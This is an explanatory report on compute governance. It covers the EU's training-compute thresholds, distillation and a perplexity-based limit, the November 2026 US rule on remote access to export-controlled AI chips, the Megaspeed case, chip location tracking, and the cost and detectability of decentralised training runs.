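
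None of these estimates covers 2026, and there are signs that progress has since sped up. OpenAI reported a steep improvement in its pre-training this year, which it attributed mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It did not say how much of the improvement came from efficiency alone.

DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a developer could match a model well above the EU threshold while staying below it, without splitting up the work or hiding anything. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B. Only 37 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of Llama's total and a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that its model did better than Llama on most of the benchmarks it tried. These are the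 company's own figures, and the EU's broader count would add any computation used to generate training data.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models pass 10^25. Compute used for leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, and the most advanced models may now be far above the threshold. The Commission can change it, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

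Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to examine the first models that reach a new level of ability, they can raise it as the leading developers move on. Society would then have some time to prepare defences before smaller developers caught up. If they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, they have to lower it each year. With threefold gains each year, the threshold would come close to 10^23 within about four years, and would then cover nearly every general-purpose model.

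### Ability that training compute leaves out

A trained model can do better on a hard problem if it works through more intermediate steps before answering. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the answer takes about 100 times as much computation, but its training compute doesn't change, so the model stays on the same side of the threshold.

Developers have also improved models by training them further after pre-training, particularly by rewarding them for solving problems correctly. The EU counts this compute toward a model's total, but a higher total doesn't always mean a more capable model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5.

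Copying from another model, known as distillation, takes even less compute. A developer has a strong model write many answers and trains a weaker one on them. Suppose the strong model has 500 billion active parameters and writes 100 billion tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this requires 10^23 FLOP. Training an existing model with 70 billion parameters on the answers takes another 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The total, including the compute used to generate the data, is about 1.4% of the EU threshold. It is also only about 2% of the compute needed to train the smaller model originally on 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third rule would not apply either.

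New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a very large one if the computation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. A cost test would still not cover the example above, which needs only 100 H100s for about six weeks. The company that runs the strong model is better placed to notice distillation, because distillation requires sending that model millions of requests.

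### Regulating large developers as firms

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing the law on the company instead of the model. The law would apply to a developer when, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop models at the frontier. The law could then cover everything these firms do, including how they protect research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage a safety system. It would still apply if a firm moved its spending from pre-training to reasoning or to other software built around the model.

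This would make detection easier in some respects. Companies already record what they spend, and auditors and tax authorities already check those records. An agency that supervises ten known firms would also face fewer false alarms than one that searches thousands of data centres. It could station staff at each firm or interview employees regularly, as bank supervisors do.

California and New York use revenue, which is easy to verify but a poor guide to a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and has nothing to sell yet. Research spending would be a better measure of such a firm. Neither measure would catch a secret government laboratory or a small team that distilled a leading model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for models and for particular uses but rely on them less. SB 53 already combines the approaches by applying its strictest rules to firms that pass both a compute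 threshold and a revenue threshold.

### Limits based on what a model has learned

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the model directly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers compare models by how well they predict text that was not in their training data. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. The score depends on the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next:

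log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI published scores for its models on its own internal code, and Microsoft later published one for a model of its own. If the scores use natural logarithms, e^(−score) gives the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
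|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit they will not pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. He suggests basing it on perplexity and other measurements. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would not become outdated as training gets more efficient, because a model that learned the same amount from less computation would get the same score.

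A limit based on perplexity would still miss some progress. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress then came largely from later training stages and reasoning. No one knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score either, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger starts.

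Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test data and on how each developer divides text into tokens. Microsoft's score can be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies use the same token system and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set. A regulator would need a common test that no developer had seen and a measure that doesn't depend on tokens, such as the score per byte of text.

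A perplexity limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse, whereas on most benchmarks they gain from a high result and regulators worry about models trained on the answers. A company close to the limit could submit an earlier version of its model or deliberately flatten its predicted probabilities. A verifier would therefore have to confirm that it had tested the model the company actually used.

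The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date in his proposal. Reuters found that he did not specify who would verify the safety milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Perplexity would also not help regulators find an undeclared model, because nobody can measure it without access to the model. A large training run, by contrast, uses electricity and chips that an outsider may notice.

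## Rented computing, chip records and the US rule of November 2026

A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider has no site for an inspector to find, but the provider's billing records show who opened the account, who pays and how many chips the customer uses.

In November 2026 the United States began using its control over chip exports to obtain these records. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that licenses exports, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the public can still comment. It took effect on 19 November. The main targets are Chinese companies, which cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips but have been able to rent them in other countries.

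### Why companies could rent what they could not buy

Export law traditionally deals with things that cross a border. When a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and only data travels. In January 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its rules, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

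The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

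In January 2024 the Commerce Department tried another way of reaching these customers. It proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who rented enough computing to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was still not binding a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order that the reporting requirement was based on.

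In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would give the bureau explicit power over remote use of controlled technology, but it has not become law. Also in January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made screening remote users a condition for licensing certain chip sales to China.

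### What triggers a licence

Under the new rule, a company that exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on outside the United States, needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). This applies even if the buyer is in a friendly country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or one of about 20 other countries under an American arms embargo, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts.

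TPP is the measure of chip power in American export rules:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

An H100 chip performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to reach 12 million TPP. At 1.4 kW each, they draw about 1.1 MW, roughly a tenth of the load at which analysts can usually find a data centre by satellite.

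Faster chips reach the trigger in smaller numbers, as the National Law Review calculates:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia's 8-bit specification for Rubin implies at least 140,000 TPP per chip, so 86 chips would be enough, and they would draw only about 0.2 MW.

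A customer can train a large model while staying just below the trigger. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. They could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, but would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The trigger measures how much computing a customer can use at once, not how much it uses in total. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day appears to exceed it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the year-long rental allows about 250 times as much computation. The advantage is that a provider can count the chips it has assigned to a customer without looking at the customer's work.

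### Split orders and customers' customers

An operator could try to stay below the trigger by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the chips at "linked data centers", meaning sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources and work together. The rule does not make clear whether an operator must also add together the chips of unrelated restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building, the operator needs a licence only if their chips count together.

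A customer that spreads its orders among independent providers is harder to detect. Suppose a company rents 700 H100s from each of ten providers whose data centres are not linked. It has 7,000 chips in total, but each provider sees only an account below the trigger. To find the total, someone would have to compare all ten providers' records and recognise the same customer in each.

The rule also covers indirect customers. A data centre operator may rent chips to a company that has no Chinese owner but trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. If the chip seller knows this, the computing counts toward the trigger. For example, a Chinese developer might pay a start-up in Singapore to rent 800 H100s and train a model. The operator's invoices would name only the start-up, so the operator would have to ask what the start-up is doing and for whom. Herbert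 Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle the operator to an answer.

Companies that rent out computing are also expected to check whether a restricted company or person directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The bureau says this will stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. The check can still fail if the customer's documents are false or a nominee holds the shares.

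### When missing information counts as knowledge

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that American export law counts awareness that the use is highly probable as knowledge. A seller might still hope to claim ignorance by not asking about a data centre's customers.

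The new rule makes that much riskier. Before selling the chips, the seller should get information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to show it to the bureau. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. The seller must then resolve the doubt, get a licence or abandon the sale.

A refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 data centres serve restricted customers above the trigger, and all 50 refuse to answer. If a fifth of the other 950 also refuse, perhaps because their contracts promise confidentiality, the seller gets 240 refusals, and only about one in five comes from a violator. Refusals by innocent operators can be even more common, as in the EU's first round of energy reporting. The presumption makes more sense as an incentive, because it gives honest operators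 a reason to collect and share the information, so that over time fewer of the refusals come from them.

A seller has the most influence over a data centre that wants to buy more chips. Once the chips are installed, the operator can find new customers without telling the seller. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule treats a change in customers as a new transfer if it takes restricted customers above the trigger, and the operator then needs a licence even if it took no part in the original sale. Sellers must warn recipients of this in writing, but an operator that ignores the warning may go unnoticed until it orders more chips or an employee or competitor reports it.

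### Existing customers and exemptions

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at 17 February 2027 and note that applying by then is not enough. They add that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", although WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the bureau has the 12 million figure in mind. The applications will give the bureau a list of operators that serve Chinese customers, but the list will leave out any that don't apply.

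The bureau also claims that some rentals were illegal before November. In its view, the 2023 restriction already applied if a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's advice that companies report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past projects contestable. An operator that believed its contracts were lawful now has to decide whether to report them, which would give the bureau evidence against it.

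In November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. A large data centre could meet this requirement and still supply many chips to a Chinese customer. A customer with 49% of a 10,000-chip site would have 4,900 chips, more than six times the new trigger if they were H100s.

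The new licence requirement has an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The customer must use the computing only for this purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to the bureau. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule's introduction contradicts this exemption by stating that data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

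The exemption would be hard to check even if the wording were clear. Companies train recommender systems on the same chips as language models, and a large internet company may need both kinds of model. Billing records show how many chips a customer rented, and power measurements might show that it was training something, but neither would establish which kind of model it trained. The company renting out the chips would need access to the customer's software to find out, or would have to take the customer's word.

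The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, the National Law Review points out, because chips installed there have never left the country. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed customer checks that would have covered American cloud providers.

### Sales to five countries

The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places where buyers are especially likely to divert chips. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any of them, whoever will use the computing. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must send the bureau monthly reports.

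The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports contain: the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other users, the model and number of chips, their TPP and the date. Together with licence applications, the reports could give the bureau a running record of chips entering the five countries. This would help it notice, for example, a small company that had bought far more chips than its known data centres could hold. The record would not include smuggled chips or those that arrived before the rule took effect.

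The bureau says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls. That gives the five countries a reason to create their own records.

### Megaspeed and Malaysia

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, shows how long a suspicion can remain unresolved when the records are spread across several countries. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers get around export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's technology for data centres in Southeast Asia. Police in Singapore said they were investigating it too. Nvidia said it had found no sign that anyone had diverted the chips.

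The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after news of his relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, which was suspected of helping to divert chips to China, Business Standard reported. It also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been criticized because his department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.

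These are allegations, and the resignation, the criticism of Lutnick and the decision not to blacklist Megaspeed don't establish whether any chips reached China. The allegations cover two activities. Moving restricted chips into China without a licence breaks American export rules, but before November those rules were commonly read as allowing a Chinese company to rent chips located in Malaysia. An inspector could test the first allegation by counting the chips in Megaspeed's data centres and comparing their serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records. Testing the second would require Megaspeed's customer accounts, and perhaps the accounts of its customers' customers.

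A claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, is similarly uncertain. According to Business Standard, he wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally import. Even if he is right, the companies might have rented the chips abroad.

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, to get a permit and notify the authorities 30 days in advance. These requirements give officials a record of chips that leave legally, but not of chips that arrive and stay. On 1 December 2026, a Malaysian minister said that the government does not know who is importing such chips. The government plans a law that would require disclosure.

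Electricity records can't fill the gap. Malaysia's power utility already searches its data for illegal cryptocurrency miners, but nobody can work out the number of chips in a building from a meter reading without knowing which chips, if any, the building holds. New data centres also fill up gradually, so a low reading may mean that the chips are idle or still in their boxes.

To count its chips, Malaysia would need importers to declare models and serial numbers, and operators to report when they install, move or scrap a chip. An import declaration alone would be out of date as soon as someone resold the equipment. It also wouldn't show who was using the chips from abroad, so a disclosure law that covered only importers would help much more with smuggling than with rentals.

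### What location tracking would add

Built-in location verification for chips would make some of these declarations easier to check. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have this feature before companies export them. Exporters would have to tell the bureau if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with it.

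One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from the city, so the chip can't be there. Delaying the reply can make the chip appear farther away, but not closer. A slow network has the same effect, so a late reply is a reason to test again, and possibly to send an inspector, but doesn't prove that the chip has moved. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip and uses it to reply from a computer nearer the server.

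Location tracking would have helped establish whether Megaspeed's chips had left its data centres, without an inspector visiting each one. It would not detect remote access, because a chip in Malaysia stays in Malaysia when a customer in Shanghai uses it. Older chips could be tracked only if their makers could add the feature through a software update.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the Chip Security Act or the Remote Access Security Act has not passed by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

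### Arguments over customer checks

Customer checks can find much smaller activities than a satellite can, and they start with a named customer. A landlord can also back them up with power readings that its tenants can't alter. Chinese companies expect the American rule to affect them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of its next models, CNA reported. His remark suggests that large, visible companies will lose access to chips, but it doesn't show how many smaller ones will hide behind intermediaries.

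The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has authority for every part of it, because the bureau had long advised that renting out computation was not an export and had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The bureau replies that it regulates the chips, and that a change in their use counts as a transfer. If a court rejected that reasoning, the bureau would probably keep its power over new sales but could lose much of its control over chips already installed abroad.

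The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules. WilmerHale sees it as a sign of disagreement within the government, which could matter for enforcement because the bureau still has to review the licences and investigate violations.

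Companies will bear much of the cost because they have to trace ownership, rewrite contracts and count the chips available to each group of related customers. Ten days before the rule took effect, Powers (2026) warned in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement while talking less with industry. Small cloud providers may be hit hardest because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a compliance department. If some stop accepting foreign customers to be safe, lawful users will also lose access.

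Confidentiality is a particular problem in shared buildings. The owner may lease a locked room to a cloud provider, which rents servers to a reseller, which sells time to the final user. Each company knows its own customer and has commercial reasons to keep that customer's name from the others, since a landlord that knew the reseller's customers could offer them a better price. Each company could report directly to the regulator, which could match the records without showing them to competitors. The American rule instead has companies pass information along the supply chain, so chip sellers may learn about the customers of data centres they supply.

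The privacy objection is stronger when the checks reach smaller customers. Few individuals rent 758 H100s, which would cost about $13 million for a year at $2 per chip per hour, and a supplier would normally want to know who was behind an order that large. But to find out whether 20 small accounts belong to one company, the provider has to collect ownership details from customers well below the trigger, including researchers and small firms with no connection to China. It also has to decide how to handle partial matches, such as a start-up with a Chinese minority investor. The bureau has not published how many lawful customers the checks have delayed or turned away, and the rule is only weeks old, so it would be too early to draw conclusions from such figures.

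## AI training spread over many small sites

With decentralised training, a developer can now train a model across many small sites over ordinary internet connections, instead of in one building or a few linked ones. A site with 16 H100s draws about 22 kW, far less than the 100 kW of an ordinary commercial building, so neither a satellite analyst nor a power company would have much reason to notice it. Start-ups and volunteers have already trained models this way in public. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could secretly do so on a scale that matters.

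### How separate sites train one model

In an ordinary training run, the chips combine their results after every step, which takes very fast cables. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, that lets each site work alone for long stretches. It goes in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
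2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. It works out how far each parameter has moved and sends off these changes.
4. The sites average the changes, apply them to the shared model and start again from the new version.

Suppose a parameter starts the round at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.52, 0.56 and 0.51. The average change is 0.03, so the next round starts from about 0.53. DiLoCo also carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, which produces much better models than plain averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google.

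Working alone saves a great deal of traffic. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 GB at two bytes per parameter. If a site sent its changes after every ten-second step, it would need a very fast connection:

20 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 16 Gbit/s

If a site sends its 20 GB of data every 500 training steps, or about every 83 minutes, its average upload rate falls to 0.03 Gbit/s. That is about half of a typical home upload speed, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts at around 0.06 Gbit/s. Sending all 20 GB at once would still take 44 minutes at the home speed, so later versions of the method send the model in pieces while training continues.

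Developers can also compress the changes each site sends. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, in rounded form, and saved the remainder for later rounds. This cut each upload for the 72-billion-parameter model from about 290 GB to 2 GB.

The sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, so the model learns less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a third. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one in a single data centre.

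Google has since removed the need for sites to keep pace with each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a central program merges the changes it has received once enough sites have sent theirs, and a site that drops out catches up later. Google designed this to stop hardware failures from halting large runs. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, an ordinary run used 40% of the chips' capacity for useful work, while a run divided into 16 groups used 86%. The same design would make a run harder to stop, because the other sites could carry on after inspectors closed one.

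### Linked campuses and volunteer networks

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse two uses of methods for spreading AI training across sites: one company linking several of its own large data centres, and projects pooling machines that belong to many people.

Companies link data centres mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre. It also quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than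 $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Campuses of this size are as visible as other large data centres, but a regulator would need the owner's records to tell whether they were all training the same model.

Volunteer networks consist of much smaller sites, but they recruit in public, so a regulator can easily learn that a run exists. In the Covenant-72B run, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) coordinated the work. Participants uploaded their model updates to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an internet company, and everyone in the network could see where. An official could have joined like anyone else. Identifying the other participants would have been harder, and nobody could have stopped the run by visiting one building.

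### The largest public runs

Prime Intellect, a start-up, finished the first well-known training run of this kind in late 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that up to 14 sites at a time trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Nous Research followed with a larger model, Consilience. Covenant AI, which grew out of the Templar project, released Covenant-72B in March 2026. Only approved participants could join the first two runs, but anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could help train Covenant-72B.

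The table lists each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%. Most FLOP figures come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved sites | 24.2% |
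| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 20 to more than 70 | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s | Not reported |
| Teutonic-I (2026) | 8.6 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Open competition | 75.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | One company | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, with a little over half the computation. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024. *ImportAI 449* mentions about 20 participants, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) mentions more than 70. The counts may differ because participants could come and go.

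Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used less than a 700th of the computation. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the developers stopped the run after about two days to save money. The run tested another way of dividing the work. In the other runs, every site had to hold a whole copy of the model, whereas Orion's developers split each copy among 16 single chips, which passed intermediate results to each other over the internet. Cruz reports that the chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place. A participant could join for $1.25 an hour, compared with about $50 for Covenant-72B. The chips were in five American data centres with good connections, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on home computers.

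Parameter counts were also misleading in 2025. Researchers trained the 107-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5-107B on an artificially slowed network. They didn't disclose how many tokens they used, and Import AI (2025) warned that the model was probably badly undertrained.

The newest model in the table, Teutonic-I, came out of a competition held between June and August 2026. Participants independently trained the current best version, using any data and hardware they liked, and a new version replaced it only if it predicted text measurably better. Of 2,163 attempts, 203 succeeded. The sites never merged their changes, so they hardly needed to communicate during training. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* acknowledges that nobody has independently reproduced the scores. The total amount of computation has not been published either, and a regulator would need records from every participant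 whose work went into the winning version to calculate it.

### How far the networks could grow

Training Covenant-72B took about 5% of the computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier runs, according to Epoch AI. Decentralised runs had been growing by a factor of about 20 a year, compared with five for frontier runs. If both trends held, they would catch up in five and a half years.

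Epoch AI thinks networks that train AI across many small sites are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In 100 days, a network of that speed could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the one for GPT-4. A network with $30 billion of equipment, the same value as Bitcoin's, could manage 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

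Growth has been slower than that trend since INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B came about 15 months later and used eight times as much computation, compared with the roughly 40 times that growth of 20 times a year would have produced. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend. In April, BlockEden.xyz described plans for a trillion-parameter run on the network that had hosted Covenant-72B, but the model that came out of it in August, Teutonic-I, had 8.6 billion parameters.

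Epoch AI's forecast concerns networks that have to attract volunteers, but a company or government that wanted to hide a training run could buy the chips itself.

### What a hidden run might cost

The most detailed estimate comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He simulated a developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents and uses 0.1 Gbit/s connections.

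| Size of run (equivalent FLOP in one data centre) | Sites | Hardware cost | FLOP for an equally good model, trained efficiently in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed reporting limit. However, the resulting model would be weaker than its training compute suggests, as the last column shows. Small sites can't hold very large models, so the simulated developer trains a smaller model for longer than is efficient. For $3.8 billion, it gets a model about as good as an efficient developer could train with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

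The costs also assume that the run can last 740 days. Rahman bases this on the idea that a slow run eventually loses to one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money:

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (yearly growth rates of chip value for money, software efficiency and investment, added together)

At current growth rates the answer is about four and a half months. It rises to two years only if a treaty has slowed all three. In four and a half months, the 34 sites would complete less than a fifth of a 10^25 run, so a developer would need more than 180 sites and over $160 million to finish it, before counting the extra losses from having more sites. Such a developer would have little reason to spread out today anyway, because the EU has no register of small computing clusters and a 10^25 run on H100s in one building draws about 4 MW, which is already hard to spot by satellite.

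The figures become less reliable as the runs get larger. Rahman based his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but his largest scenarios involve up to 250 times as many copies. He checked the simulator against Covenant-72B, which did better than he had assumed, but that run used about 200 times less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP. He also assumes that the developer can find tens of trillions of tokens of good training data.

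### Ways to find the sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are his judgements, not test results.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
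| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory per cluster | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Slower connections would make evasion much more expensive. At 0.01 Gbit/s, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But a government would have to slow down ordinary households too, and Rahman doesn't recommend this. He also rejects traffic monitoring, because each site would need less than 0.04 Gbit/s, well within the range of a normal household, and most internet traffic is encrypted.

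**Chip tracking** looks more promising because decentralised training wastes computation, so a developer needs more chips than it would in one building. However, a chip register has to be almost complete to reveal these runs. The 4,706 sites in Rahman's largest scenario would hold about 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. The 34-site run would need only about 540 H100-equivalents. Most existing chips can't report their location, and a developer could use older, untracked chips alongside newer ones.

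A company that spends $441 million on chips leaves invoices and bank transfers that forensic accountants could trace, even if it splits the purchase into small orders. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment to stay below a reporting limit, and Rahman suggests that auditors could look for the same pattern in chip purchases. This would be harder in the 10^24 scenario, because $1.6 million is an unremarkable sum for a technology company.

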